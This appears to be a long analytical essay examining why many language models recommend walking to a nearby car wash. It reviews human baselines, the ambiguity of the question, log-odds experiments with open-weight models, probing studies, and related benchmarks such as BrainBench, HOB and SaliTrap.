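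Ten runs per model are too few to show that all 46 models are worse than the human sample. By the exact method used earlier for GPT-5, the 40 models that scored two or less are clearly below 71.5 per cent. The other six, which scored from four to seven, could be as good as the human sample or better. A model with a true rate of 71.5 per cent would get ten runs out of ten about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the five perfect scores are good but not overwhelming evidence that those models beat the people.

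A more basic problem with comparing GPT-5's 70 per cent to the human 71.5 per cent is that the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 was asked ten times, so its score estimates how often that one model answers correctly. The human figure comes from many different people, so it estimates what share of people choose "drive", not how consistent any one person is.

Two different populations could produce the same 71.5 per cent. In one, 71.5 per cent of people always say "drive" and the rest always say "walk". If Rapidata asked everyone ten times, 71.5 per cent would be right every time. In the other, each person has a 71.5 per cent chance of saying "drive" each time, and only about 3.5 per cent would be right ten times in a row. Real people are presumably in between, and probably closer to the first case, since someone who has noticed that the car has to be at the car wash is unlikely to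 forget it on the next attempt. To support the statement that GPT-5 answered "about as reliably as the average human", Wunderlich would need repeated answers from the same people.

The single run is a closer match to the human survey, because each model also answered once. In that run, 21 per cent of the models answered "drive", compared with 71.5 per cent of the people. Random pressing or translation problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap, since they would be more likely to lower the human score than to raise it. But Opper's 53 models are not a sample of a wider population of models.

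More than a quarter of Wunderlich's own sample chose walking, although he opens his report by saying that "any human instinctively knows" the answer. These people may all have known that a car has to be at a car wash, and would probably have remembered it with a dirty car in front of them. If so, the test measures whether someone uses a fact they know when answering a quick question. The same interpretation should apply to the models, several of which stated that the car had to go to the wash and then recommended walking.

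### The case that the question is ambiguous

Some critics took the 28.5 per cent as a sign that the question is flawed. The question does not specify where the car is, or even that the speaker plans to wash it at the car wash. The speaker could be going there to buy supplies or to collect a car that someone else dropped off.

These possibilities sound far-fetched, but the objection has a stronger version. People normally assume that a speaker has a sensible reason for asking a question. One Hacker News commenter connected this to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners interpret speech by assuming the speaker is being cooperative. Someone at home with a dirty car who wants to take it through a car wash has no reason to ask whether to walk, so a listener who hears the question may conclude that walking is a real option and that the car must be somewhere else. Another commenter,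 layer8, wrote under felix089's post that an intelligent mind would wonder why anyone was asking.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that 2 per cent of people heading for a car wash have already left their car there, and that one in ten of them would ask whether to walk or drive, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. Out of 100,000 people, 200 with a car at the wash would ask the question, and so would 98 with a car elsewhere. A listener should then think the car is about twice as likely to be at the wash as elsewhere, although few people heading for a car wash have already left their car there.

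However, this calculation leaves out two things. Someone whose car is already at the wash can drive there only in a second car, so asking whether to drive suggests that the car is at home. Also, some people ask the question as a riddle, and by mid-February 2026 they were probably the great majority of those asking it. A listener who suspects a riddle has no reason to assume there is a second car, and should answer "drive".

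### Whether ambiguity explains the models' answers

Even if the question is ambiguous, the models may have failed for some other reason. The best evidence that ambiguity played a part is the Hacker News report mentioned earlier. The user suspected that GPT-5.2 had assumed the car was already at the car wash. When the user added that the car was at home, the model switched to driving and suggested walking over first only to check for a queue.

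The extra sentence removed an ambiguity, but it also drew attention to where the car was, which could help a model that had overlooked the car. Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a set of 100 everyday scenarios. To a scenario about a couch, for example, they added either the relevant fact that it was too heavy to carry or an irrelevant one about its fabric cover. Across the scenarios, the relevant facts raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 80 to 97 per cent, while the irrelevant ones left it at about 81. The model needed the relevant fact, not just more detail about the object, but this doesn't show whether it had first understood the situation differently or had failed to work out what the situation required.

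Stating the car's location did not always help, either. One commenter told ChatGPT that the car was 50 metres from the car wash and still got the wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave some wrong answers even when Jo's prompt said where the car was. Unclear wording can't fully explain these failures.

The models' explanations also give the objection little support, because they focus on the short distance. If an answer had assumed that the car was already at the wash, that would have been a much better reason to recommend walking, and the explanation would probably have mentioned it. Several explanations instead mentioned the bother of starting the engine, which suggests a car close at hand. Claude Opus 4.5's answer came closest to the other reading, with its plan to walk over and then drive the car through the wash. Some answers may still have relied on an unstated assumption.

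Another experiment in the comments on felix089's post fits the stronger version of the objection better. A user added "(Hint: trick question)" to the prompt, and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1, which had scored zero in Opper's ten runs, answered "drive". The hint doesn't give the car's location. It does tell the model not to assume that the speaker has a real choice, but it may just have prompted a more careful answer. With the same hint, Claude Haiku still recommended walking. The user reported only one answer from each model, so either result could be luck.

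### How trained raters answered similar questions

Li and colleagues also collected human answers, under much better conditions. They trained 22 people, paid them 35 dollars an hour and asked them to judge everyday scenarios with hidden constraints. Besides choosing one of the two actions, the raters could answer "both", "depends" or "neither", so anyone who found a scenario ambiguous could say so. When the constraint applied, the raters chose the action it required in 96.5 per cent of their ratings.

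This is far higher than 71.5 per cent, but the researchers call the figure optimistic because they used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. Five raters judged each version of a scenario, and at least four had to agree on the action, so the final set could not have scored below 80 per cent. Of 141 candidates, 41 were left out. The raters also saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already judged, which may have made some later answers easier.

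The car wash question was probably among the rejected candidates. In an earlier set of prompts, the same researchers gave the label A1-001 to a question about getting a car washed before a road trip, at a car wash five minutes away. That label also appears in the list of candidates that failed the raters' checks even after a rewrite. The list does not show which check the question failed. The raters may have disagreed about whether to drive, or they may have found one of the altered versions unnatural, so the rejection does not prove that the question is ambiguous. The rejection does mean that the 96.5 per cent figure probably includes no ratings of the question that Rapidata's respondents answered.

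A similar question, about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, did pass, and at least four of the five raters chose driving. Careful readers can evidently agree on such a question without being told every detail of the situation.

The two human results differ by 25 percentage points, and differences between the participants probably explain only part of that. On Teikari's picture questions, where both groups saw the same material, the paid participants scored 6.4 points higher. Much of the remaining difference may come from the selection of scenarios, or from the car wash question being harder than the others. To find out, someone would have to give the original wording to trained raters, let them answer "depends", and ask them why.

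## Why a short distance leads models to say walk

The usual explanation is that the models have learned to connect short distances with walking. People mostly write about walking to nearby places and driving to distant ones, so a model trained on their text learns to follow "50 meters" with "walk". Wunderlich describes this as a rule of thumb that most of the models could not override. Tang (2026) gives the same explanation for questions of this type in *BrainBench*, a set of 100 brainteasers for language models, and adds that the models know a car has to be at a car wash but fail to use that knowledge when they answer.

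Neither of them tested this explanation directly, but the wrong answers fit it. When Jo sorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, about 70 per cent treated the question as only about distance. Another 20 per cent gave supporting reasons such as saving fuel. The remaining 10 per cent acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

### The frame problem

AI researchers have long asked how a reasoner can tell that the car's location matters when nobody has mentioned it. McCarthy and Hayes encountered a version of this question, the original frame problem, in 1969, when they found that they had to tell a planning program what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. The program could not prove that this plan would work until they added that someone who has a telephone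 still has it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a program could need up to 100,000 such statements, nearly all of them trivial.

Philosophers later used the name "frame problem" for the broader puzzle of how anyone finds the few facts that matter to a decision without first checking all the facts that don't. McCarthy also described the related qualification problem, which is that any action depends on more conditions than anyone can list. Driving to a car wash, for example, requires a key, a car that starts, an open road and a car wash that is open. People rarely think about these conditions unless one of them is in doubt. The car wash question is closest to the qualification problem, because the answer depends on one unstated condition out of many.

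Jo calls the question a clean modern example of the frame problem because people immediately infer that the car is at home and the model does not. The comparison only partly works. A logical planner can use only the facts it has been given or can derive, while a language model has been trained on a huge number of associations and usually produces the relevant facts unprompted. Several models in Opper's test answered "walk" even though their responses included the fact that the car had to go to the wash, so that fact did not have enough influence on the answer.

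### Measuring the effect of distance

Li and colleagues measured this influence in seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can run such a model and read the exact probability it gives to each possible next word. Five were Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

The models did not write answers in this experiment. The researchers gave each model the question, started its reply with "Final:", and read off the probabilities that the next word would be "WALK" or "DRIVE". They combined the two into a score:

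*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

The score is the log-odds of walking, which is positive when "walk" is more likely than "drive" and negative when it is less likely. When the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, Qwen3.5-27B scored +6.1. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power 6.1 gives 446, so "walk" was 446 times as likely as "drive", a probability of 99.8 per cent. When the destination was a car wash at the same distance, the score was +2.4, which makes "walk" 11 times as likely, or about 92 per cent. Needing the car cut the odds of walking by a factor of 40, but "walk" was still much more likely than "drive".

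Li and colleagues repeated this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving to the car wash is right at every distance, while walking to the coffee shop makes sense when it is near and driving when it is far. If the need for the car determined the decision, the car wash score would stay below zero however short the distance. If it were one influence among others, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee shop curve but sit lower.

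The results looked much more like the second pattern. In every model, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee shop score did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The car wash score was on average 2.0 to 10.1 lower than the coffee shop score.

| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Car wash: first distance favouring "drive" | Coffee shop: first distance favouring "drive" |
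|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

Six of the seven models favoured walking to the car wash until it was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The need for the car affected all of them, and it affected Qwen3-4B most. But Qwen3-4B also had by far the strongest preference for walking to a nearby coffee shop, so it still recommended walking to the car wash more firmly than any other model. Larger models did not do consistently better. Qwen3-14B favoured walking more strongly than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

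The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly, even if one is much flatter than the other. Li and colleagues describe the difference between the curves as roughly constant, but for Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 metres, compared with an average of 4.9. In five of the seven models, the need for the car had a larger effect at 10 metres than it did on average, but the effect was still too small to change the answer in the six models that failed.

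The scores also show each model's immediate preference between two words, which may differ from the advice it would write. GPT-OSS-20B favoured "walk" for the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres. The model would be unlikely to recommend walking that far if it could reason before answering, so part of its score probably reflects a general preference for the word "walk" in this position.

The experiment also suggests that Jo's version, with the car wash 100 metres away, was not much easier than the original with 50, at least for the seven models tested. Li and colleagues scored six wordings of the question at 100 metres. Each model's average was within about one point of its score at 10 metres, and for three models it was slightly further towards walking.

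In a separate test, the researchers replaced either the distance or the goal of washing the car with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a contradictory one ("100km away from my home" for the distance, "buy a coffee" for the goal). Changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal had smaller effects, and their direction varied. How much more the distance mattered depended heavily on the replacement, partly because 100 kilometres is such an extreme change, so Li and colleagues conclude only that the distance mattered more.

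They also asked about filling up at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across the three errands, the six failing models favoured driving in only 9 of 108 cases. The tyre question is a poor test because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and the same paper elsewhere uses it as an example of a plan that won't work. The petrol question is better, although someone could walk there with a can.

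The same models did well when the unstated condition had a larger effect. In one set of questions, a cheap business could not provide the service the user needed, and the researchers varied its price. Five of the six models chose the business that could provide it, whatever the price. In another set, someone had to get a heavy purchase home, and four of the six answered correctly at every distance. The scores in both sets still shifted with price or distance, but not enough to make these models answer wrongly. This suggests that the models can act on unstated conditions, and that a short distance is unusually likely to make them ignore one.

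### Why GPT-OSS-120B gave two different results

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model in the study that favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. The need for the car lowered its score by an average of 2.5, about the same as for Qwen3.5-27B, which failed. GPT-OSS-120B differed because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it scored only +0.9, or about a 71 per cent probability of choosing to walk. If it had started from Qwen3.5-27B's +6.1, the same reduction would have left it at +3.6, and it would have recommended walking too.

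In Opper's test, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten runs. Li and colleagues' average score implies a probability of about 92 per cent for a correct answer. At that rate, the chance of one or fewer correct answers in ten is roughly one in a billion, so bad luck can't explain the result.

The longer distance in Li and colleagues' main version is also unlikely to be the explanation, since the model favoured driving at 10 metres too. The wording could have played a part. The study's standard question asked about getting the car washed at a place "100m away from my home", which hints more strongly than Opper's version at where the car is. But the model favoured driving in all six wordings the researchers tried, so the wording would have to matter a great deal.

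The most likely cause is that the two tests asked for answers in different forms. GPT-OSS-120B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Opper also asked for an explanation, whereas Li and colleagues made it choose a word immediately. If the model's reasoning tends to start with how short the distance is, a weak preference for driving could disappear before it answers.

Li and colleagues' other tests offer some support for this. The model was right 32 per cent of the time when it wrote answers to questions in which some object had to be at the destination, and 48 per cent of the time when it chose between two labelled options in a different set of such questions. The first result is much closer to its 10 per cent in Opper's trial than to the 92 per cent, and the second is about halfway between them. But most of the questions were about other errands, so these results do not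 isolate the effect of writing. A direct test would use Opper's exact prompt and compare the two probabilities before and after the model writes its reasoning.

The smaller GPT-OSS-20B shows no such conflict. Its average score of +2.3 implies it should answer "drive" about 9 per cent of the time, and it did so in one of Opper's ten runs. No other model appears in both tests, so it is unclear how often immediate preferences match written answers.

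### Whether the models lack the knowledge

The explanations that several of the models gave Opper suggest they know a car has to be at a car wash, so a lack of that knowledge is unlikely to be why they said walk. Replies to a follow-up question from Jo also suggest this. Whenever Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong or unclear answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no system prompt, the model had failed all 20 runs, but it corrected itself in 95 per cent of them when challenged. With two other versions of the prompt, it corrected itself every time it was challenged.

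Jo admits that the follow-up is a leading question. It reveals the problem and shows that the user disagrees, so a model that tends to agree with users would also change its answer. Jo suggests that "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer challenge.

Wu and colleagues investigated the same issue with requests that contain an impossible step, such as carrying sand in an open funnel. These came from SaliTrap, their collection of tasks that hide such a step among prices, times and distances. Sometimes a model noticed the problem and went ahead with the plan or calculation anyway. The researchers collected all of these cases from four models and asked about each one again in three ways:

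- They repeated the request with a note that its premise might be impossible.
- They repeated it and told the model that it was a trap containing an impossible premise.
- They dropped the request and asked only whether the step itself was possible.

They then counted how often the model now identified the problem and declined to go along with it. They call this share the liberation rate.

| How the researchers asked again | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
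|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the premise might be impossible | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Said that the request was a trap | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Asked only about the step | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

The last row is the most informative, because asking about the step alone helps the model less than announcing a trap does. All four models still answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge but the framing of the original request had suppressed it.

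This is convincing for the cases they tested but not surprising, because a model that had noticed the problem the first time had already shown that it knew about it. The researchers did not go back to the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, although these were far more common for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. In those cases the model may really lack the knowledge, and they most closely resemble a car wash answer that discusses only the distance. The paper also reports no comparison with requests that were possible, so some of the success may come from models objecting to almost anything when asked whether it can be done.

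Even so, a model that can explain how an engine works probably knows that a car wash washes cars on the premises. Missing knowledge more plausibly explains Wu and colleagues' more obscure examples, such as a compass in a strong magnetic field.

### Reluctance to question the user

Models may also avoid challenging what a user says. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A question that offers walking as an option implies that walking would work, and a model might accept this even when it is clearly wrong. Wu and colleagues collected cases in which a model noticed an impossible step but built its plan around it anyway, which looks like this kind of compliance.

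Reluctance to disagree explains the car wash failure less well. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model has to reject the request to be correct, but the car wash question offers the correct answer as one of its two options, so a model can say "drive" without contradicting anyone. Reluctance to disagree also doesn't explain why the answer depends on distance. The user offers the same two options at 50 metres and at 5 kilometres, yet six of the seven models in Li and colleagues' experiment favoured walking at 50 metres and switched to driving before the distance reached 5 kilometres.

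A weaker form of compliance may still contribute, if models answer as though the question implies that walking is possible for some reason. This is close to the argument that the question is ambiguous, which the models' explanations did little to support.

### What the answers can't reveal

Li and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as doing the same kind of computation as the models that failed, but with a different balance between distance and the need for the car. Their measurements fit this description but also fit others.

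A reader could understand that the car has to be at the car wash but think there is a 15 per cent chance that it is already there. If it is, the reader would treat the trip like a walk to the coffee shop. At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-120B gave walking to the coffee shop a probability of 71 per cent. A reader with the same preference would walk to the car wash with a probability of 15 per cent of 71 per cent, or about 11 per cent, which is the model's actual figure. That probability would also fall with distance, because a longer walk is less attractive even if the car is already at the wash. The 15 per cent is an invented number that happens to fit, but it shows that a sloping curve doesn't prove that a model has failed to take the car into account. This explanation is less plausible for the six failing models, which would have to put the chance that the car was already there above 90 per cent.

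Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe how the answers depend on the question, not how the models produce them. To learn how models produce the answers, researchers have to look at the numbers a model computes internally. Li, Krishnan and Padman, three members of the same team, did this with two models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026). They used 100 everyday scenarios, each with one version where the hidden constraint applied and one where it did not.

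The researchers first trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two versions apart using only a model's internal numbers at the end of the question. It was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, so both models carried information that distinguished the two versions. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favoured the right answer (0.13 and 0.22).

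The researchers then tried to make the models use this information. They ran each model on a version of the scenario that stated the constraint explicitly, copied some of the model's internal numbers, and inserted them while it processed the ordinary version. This raised the average log-odds of the right answer from 1.4 to 7.8 in Qwen3-14B. It had little effect when the constraint did not apply, so it did more than push the model towards the cautious option. The procedure changed almost nothing in GPT-OSS-20B.

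The Qwen3-14B result is the best evidence so far that a model can contain the relevant information but not make enough use of it. Some doubt remains about what the probe detected, because the two versions of a scenario differ in wording as well as in whether the constraint applies, and a classifier can pick up on consistent differences in wording. The GPT-OSS-20B failure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers inserted the numbers at only one of the model's many layers, or stages of processing, and the information that affects its decision may be elsewhere.

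## Whether the failure extends beyond this question

Wunderlich presents the car wash question as a warning about business software. He argues that it is a toy problem with one logical step, while real applications involve much longer chains of reasoning. He asks how models handle "actual business logic" if 90 per cent of them can't handle this question reliably. The 90 per cent refers to the 48 of 53 models that gave at least one wrong answer in ten runs.

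The argument assumes that a model that fails an easy task will also fail harder ones. That would be reasonable if the question required too much reasoning for the models, but they more likely fail because the short distance is misleading. A long business task without such a misleading detail may be easier for the same model than this question, and another short task with one may be just as hard.

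Wunderlich's scores are also a poor guide to general ability. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, answered correctly in all ten runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered correctly in none. Yet OpenAI's developer reference page for GPT-5.2 describes the model as the company's previous frontier model for complex professional work.

Different settings may explain part of this contrast. GPT-5.2 very likely answered Opper's question with its reasoning turned off, the lowest of five settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports results on factual errors from the highest available setting, with a search tool added. A score of zero on one question at the lowest setting is weak evidence of how the model would do at the setting a business would choose for difficult work.

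### Two public reactions and two researchers

In IBM's article on the question, the staff writer Euny Hong describes two camps on social media. Sceptics took the wrong answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent. One wrote that a model that fails the car wash test has no chance of passing the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The other camp blamed the questioners for leaving out information the model needed.

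The two IBM researchers Hong interviewed didn't fully agree with either camp. Chris Hay said language models can make such mistakes when a kind of question is new to them. He added that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. Opper's results fit this only loosely, since the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite never failed and Kimi K2 Thinking usually failed.

Marina Danilevsky, who manages IBM's work on conversational technology, said such challenges test whether a model can work out what a user means. She said people do this partly from experience. For example, a doctor can often tell what a patient needs to know even when the patient can't. Neither researcher thought models should ask for clarification every time, because users would soon lose patience. Danilevsky believed models had since learned the car wash question, but that anyone could invent a new one they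 would get wrong.

Hong describes another such question, from Phil Nguyen, who posts videos of himself teasing chatbots. Nguyen told several of them that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The chatbots replied that nobody could drink from it, though the cup was just upside down. The models that failed the car wash test made the opposite mistake by missing an obstacle that did exist.

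Anecdotes like this can't establish how often models make either mistake. For that, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

### Other things that have to come along

The car must be at the car wash to be washed. This is a presence constraint, a hidden requirement that some object be at the destination. Five of the 100 questions in Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, are of this type. One asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a rental car. Another asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired.

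Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40 per cent on these five questions, which tied for the lowest average among Tang's 20 categories. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got none right, as in Opper's trial. The other six averaged 53 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 73 per cent, although it had answered the car wash question correctly every time.

Tang describes ten runs per question, but these percentages come from three. The paper gives a total of 300 answers per model for 100 questions, and the published category scores differ in steps of about 6.7 points, or one answer in 15. With ten runs, each model would have given 50 answers per category, and the steps would be 2 points. The 73 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore 11 correct answers out of 15.

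Li and colleagues tested more situations of this type in their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), the earlier set of prompts that included a car wash before a road trip. Of its 500 prompts, 142 are base scenarios with a hidden constraint, and most of the rest are altered versions of these. The published percentages imply that 18 of the 142 have a presence constraint. Fourteen models each gave ten free-form answers to every prompt, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers.

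On average, the models were right 61.5 per cent of the time in the presence scenarios. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro highest, at 91.1 per cent. Two people regraded 300 answers, with doubtful ones deliberately over-represented, and agreed with Qwen3-32B's grades about 90 per cent of the time. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such large differences between models.

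The table compares six models that both Opper and Li and colleagues tested.

| Model | Car wash question, correct runs out of 10 | HOB presence scenarios | All HOB scenarios with a hidden constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 80.6% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 41.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 31.7% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 63.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60.0% | 86.0% |

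GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly in Opper's trial, but they were right about 60 per cent of the time in other presence scenarios and 86 per cent across all hidden constraints. Scoring zero on this question therefore doesn't mean they can't handle unstated requirements, or even requirements of this type.

Five of the six models did worse on the car wash question than on the presence scenarios. The format may have contributed, since Li and colleagues did not make the models fill in a form. The question is probably also harder for models than most of its type, as one would expect of a question that became famous because models failed it.

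### Other unstated conditions

Li and colleagues classify each HOB scenario by the detail that misleads the model and the condition the model misses. The misleading detail can be a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a name that sounds right, such as "gas station" for someone who needs a tyre repaired. The missed conditions fall into five families.

| Family | What the model has to notice | Example | Average accuracy |
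|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | A step or time window has not been met | The shop is already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | The business does not offer the service | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | The chosen means cannot do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
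| Validity | A precondition fails | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

In one capability scenario, a user asks for the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs, and whether to carry it alone or hire movers. The word "quickest" favours carrying it, but the safe is too heavy for one person. Questions like this rarely misled models.

Models also miss other kinds of unstated conditions, but much less often. Average accuracy over all 142 scenarios was 84.2 per cent. The presence scenarios make up only 13 per cent of the set but account for about 31 per cent of the wrong answers, and without them the average would be about 88 per cent. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models, and it was again the hardest in the team's later set of 100 more carefully matched scenarios.

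An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper gave a worse headline result, that no model exceeded 75 per cent, and Li and colleagues repeat it in their study of models' internal numbers. Under that measure, a prompt counts as correct only if all ten answers were right. The result also combines scenarios that have a hidden constraint with others from which the researchers had removed it, and the revised paper warns against reading it as a measure of how well models overcome misleading details. On the 142 scenarios with the hidden constraint, the models got all ten answers right in 69.3 per cent of cases, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 84.5 per cent.

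HOB also includes strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading detail in 19 scenarios. Average accuracy rose from 70.0 per cent with the strong version to 76.1 with the medium and 84.3 with the weak. This fits the idea that the detail competes with the hidden constraint, as the experiments with different distances also suggested. But the versions differ in other ways. In the car wash family, the weak version puts the car wash two miles away, so a model could recommend driving just because two miles is a long walk. The strong version puts it 50 metres away but never mentions wanting to wash a car, so it is questionable whether "drive" should count as the correct answer.

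BrainBench covers a wider range of mistakes, many of which have nothing to do with travel. In one question, the internet connection is down and the choice is between googling the troubleshooting steps and calling the provider. Others depend on stereotypes, such as the assumption that a surgeon must be a man. Average accuracy was lowest, at 40 per cent, for presence constraints and for questions about what someone could see from a given position. It was highest, at 95 per cent, for questions about exponential growth. Over all 100 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 39.7 per cent, while the other six models scored between 70.7 and 80.3 per cent.

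Tang's results only weakly support Hay's view that thinking solves the problem. With thinking mode on, GPT-5.4 gave ten more correct answers out of 300 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave nine more. These gains of about 3 percentage points each could easily be due to chance. On the five presence questions, GPT-5.4 gained two correct answers out of 15 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost one. Tang suggests that too much thinking can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer, but differences this small can't show whether that happened here.

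BrainBench has no formal human baseline either. Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not test them on anyone. Rapidata's survey showed that such an assumption can be wrong. The lack of human answers matters most for the three questions that no model got right in any run. Tang calls them shared blind spots, but a confusing question or a wrong answer key would produce the same result.

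### Requests that nobody could carry out

Wu and colleagues reported in July 2026 that models scored much lower on SaliTrap, their collection of 1,145 impossible requests. In one, a user has 320 amusement park game tokens and wants to buy 280 yuan worth of goods at a supermarket that is offering 30 yuan off. The user asks how much to pay in tokens and how much change to expect. The arithmetic is easy, but a supermarket won't accept the tokens. In another, someone plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam they have already taken.

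The requests fall into four types:

- The tool lacks a property that the task needs, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water (195 requests).
- The surroundings stop the tool from working, such as a lighter under water (164).
- The plan reverses time or requires something that no body can do (301).
- The user offers a substitute that the rules don't allow, such as the game tokens (485).

Claude Opus 4.7 did best among the 12 models tested, avoiding the trap in 54.8 per cent of requests. GPT-5.5 followed with 45.5 per cent, and eight of the models scored below 30 per cent. MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8 per cent.

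These scores don't estimate how often the models make such mistakes in everyday use, and Wu and colleagues write that they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses rather than to measure their everyday frequency. They kept only requests that had already made a model fail. They showed each candidate request to one of four strong models. If that model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better. If the first model failed and the request sounded natural enough, they repeated the trial five times and kept the request only if the failure was stable. A benchmark built this way will produce low scores even if models handle nearly all ordinary requests well.

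The selection also makes the ranking of models less reliable. Wu and colleagues found failures using four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) that were also among the 12 they tested. Each of the four was therefore tested on some requests it had already failed, which probably lowered its score compared with the other eight. The 1,145 requests are also not fully independent, because the researchers kept up to five versions of each underlying idea. The benchmark may contain as few as 229 ideas.

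The scoring was also strict. To succeed, a model had to identify the problem early and decline to go through with the plan. A model that began calculating, noticed the problem later and warned the user could still fail. A response that never questions the request is a closer equivalent to answering "walk" in the car wash test. Claude Opus 4.7 gave such a response to 31.1 per cent of the requests, and the other models to between 28.6 and 60.0 per cent.

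It is unclear how many responses noticed the problem late. For Claude Opus 4.7, the published shares for avoiding the trap, never questioning the request, and noticing the problem but complying anyway add up to 99.4 per cent. That leaves about 0.6 per cent for late noticing, but another ratio in the same paper implies about 12 per cent.

The requests contain six numbers on average, and models avoided the trap less often when a request had more numbers. This held for all four types. It suggests that numbers prompt models to calculate, much as "50 meters" seems to prompt them to compare ways to travel. But requests with more numbers may also be longer or more complicated, and Wu and colleagues did not test the same request with more or fewer numbers.

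Even without these problems, SaliTrap would test a different skill from the car wash question, because a model has to reject the user's plan instead of choosing between two options. Every request in it is also impossible, so a model that called every plan impossible would get a perfect score, even if it made the same mistake as the chatbots that declared the upside-down cup useless.

### How far the three benchmarks agree

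Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are the only models that appear in all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.3 per cent on BrainBench, 88.9 per cent on HOB's scenarios with a hidden constraint and 44.5 per cent on SaliTrap. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7, 84.0 and 41.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 led by less than seven points on each benchmark, while each model's own score varied by more than 40 points across the three. The scores evidently depended far more on how the researchers chose and scored their questions than on which of these two models answered them.

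The results of BrainBench and HOB agree most closely. Different researchers wrote the two sets of questions, but in both sets, those where an object had to be at the destination were the hardest for models, or tied for hardest. The average scores on these questions differ by about 20 points, but BrainBench includes two old models that got none of them right. Its other six models averaged 53 per cent, which is fairly close to HOB's 61.5 given that BrainBench has only five such questions.

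SaliTrap can't confirm this pattern because it has no category for presence constraints. Its closest equivalent to HOB's capability family is a group of requests in which a tool can't do the job. Models averaged 91 per cent on the capability family in HOB, but the best model on SaliTrap's version, GPT-5.5, avoided the trap only 52.8 per cent of the time. Much of the difference is probably because SaliTrap's requests were selected for having already caused failures, and because models had to reject the user's plan.

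The failures also occur in Chinese. Tang gave the eight models a Chinese translation of BrainBench as well, and their average score fell only slightly, from 66.6 to 64.0 per cent. The examples Wu and colleagues published are translations of requests written in Chinese.

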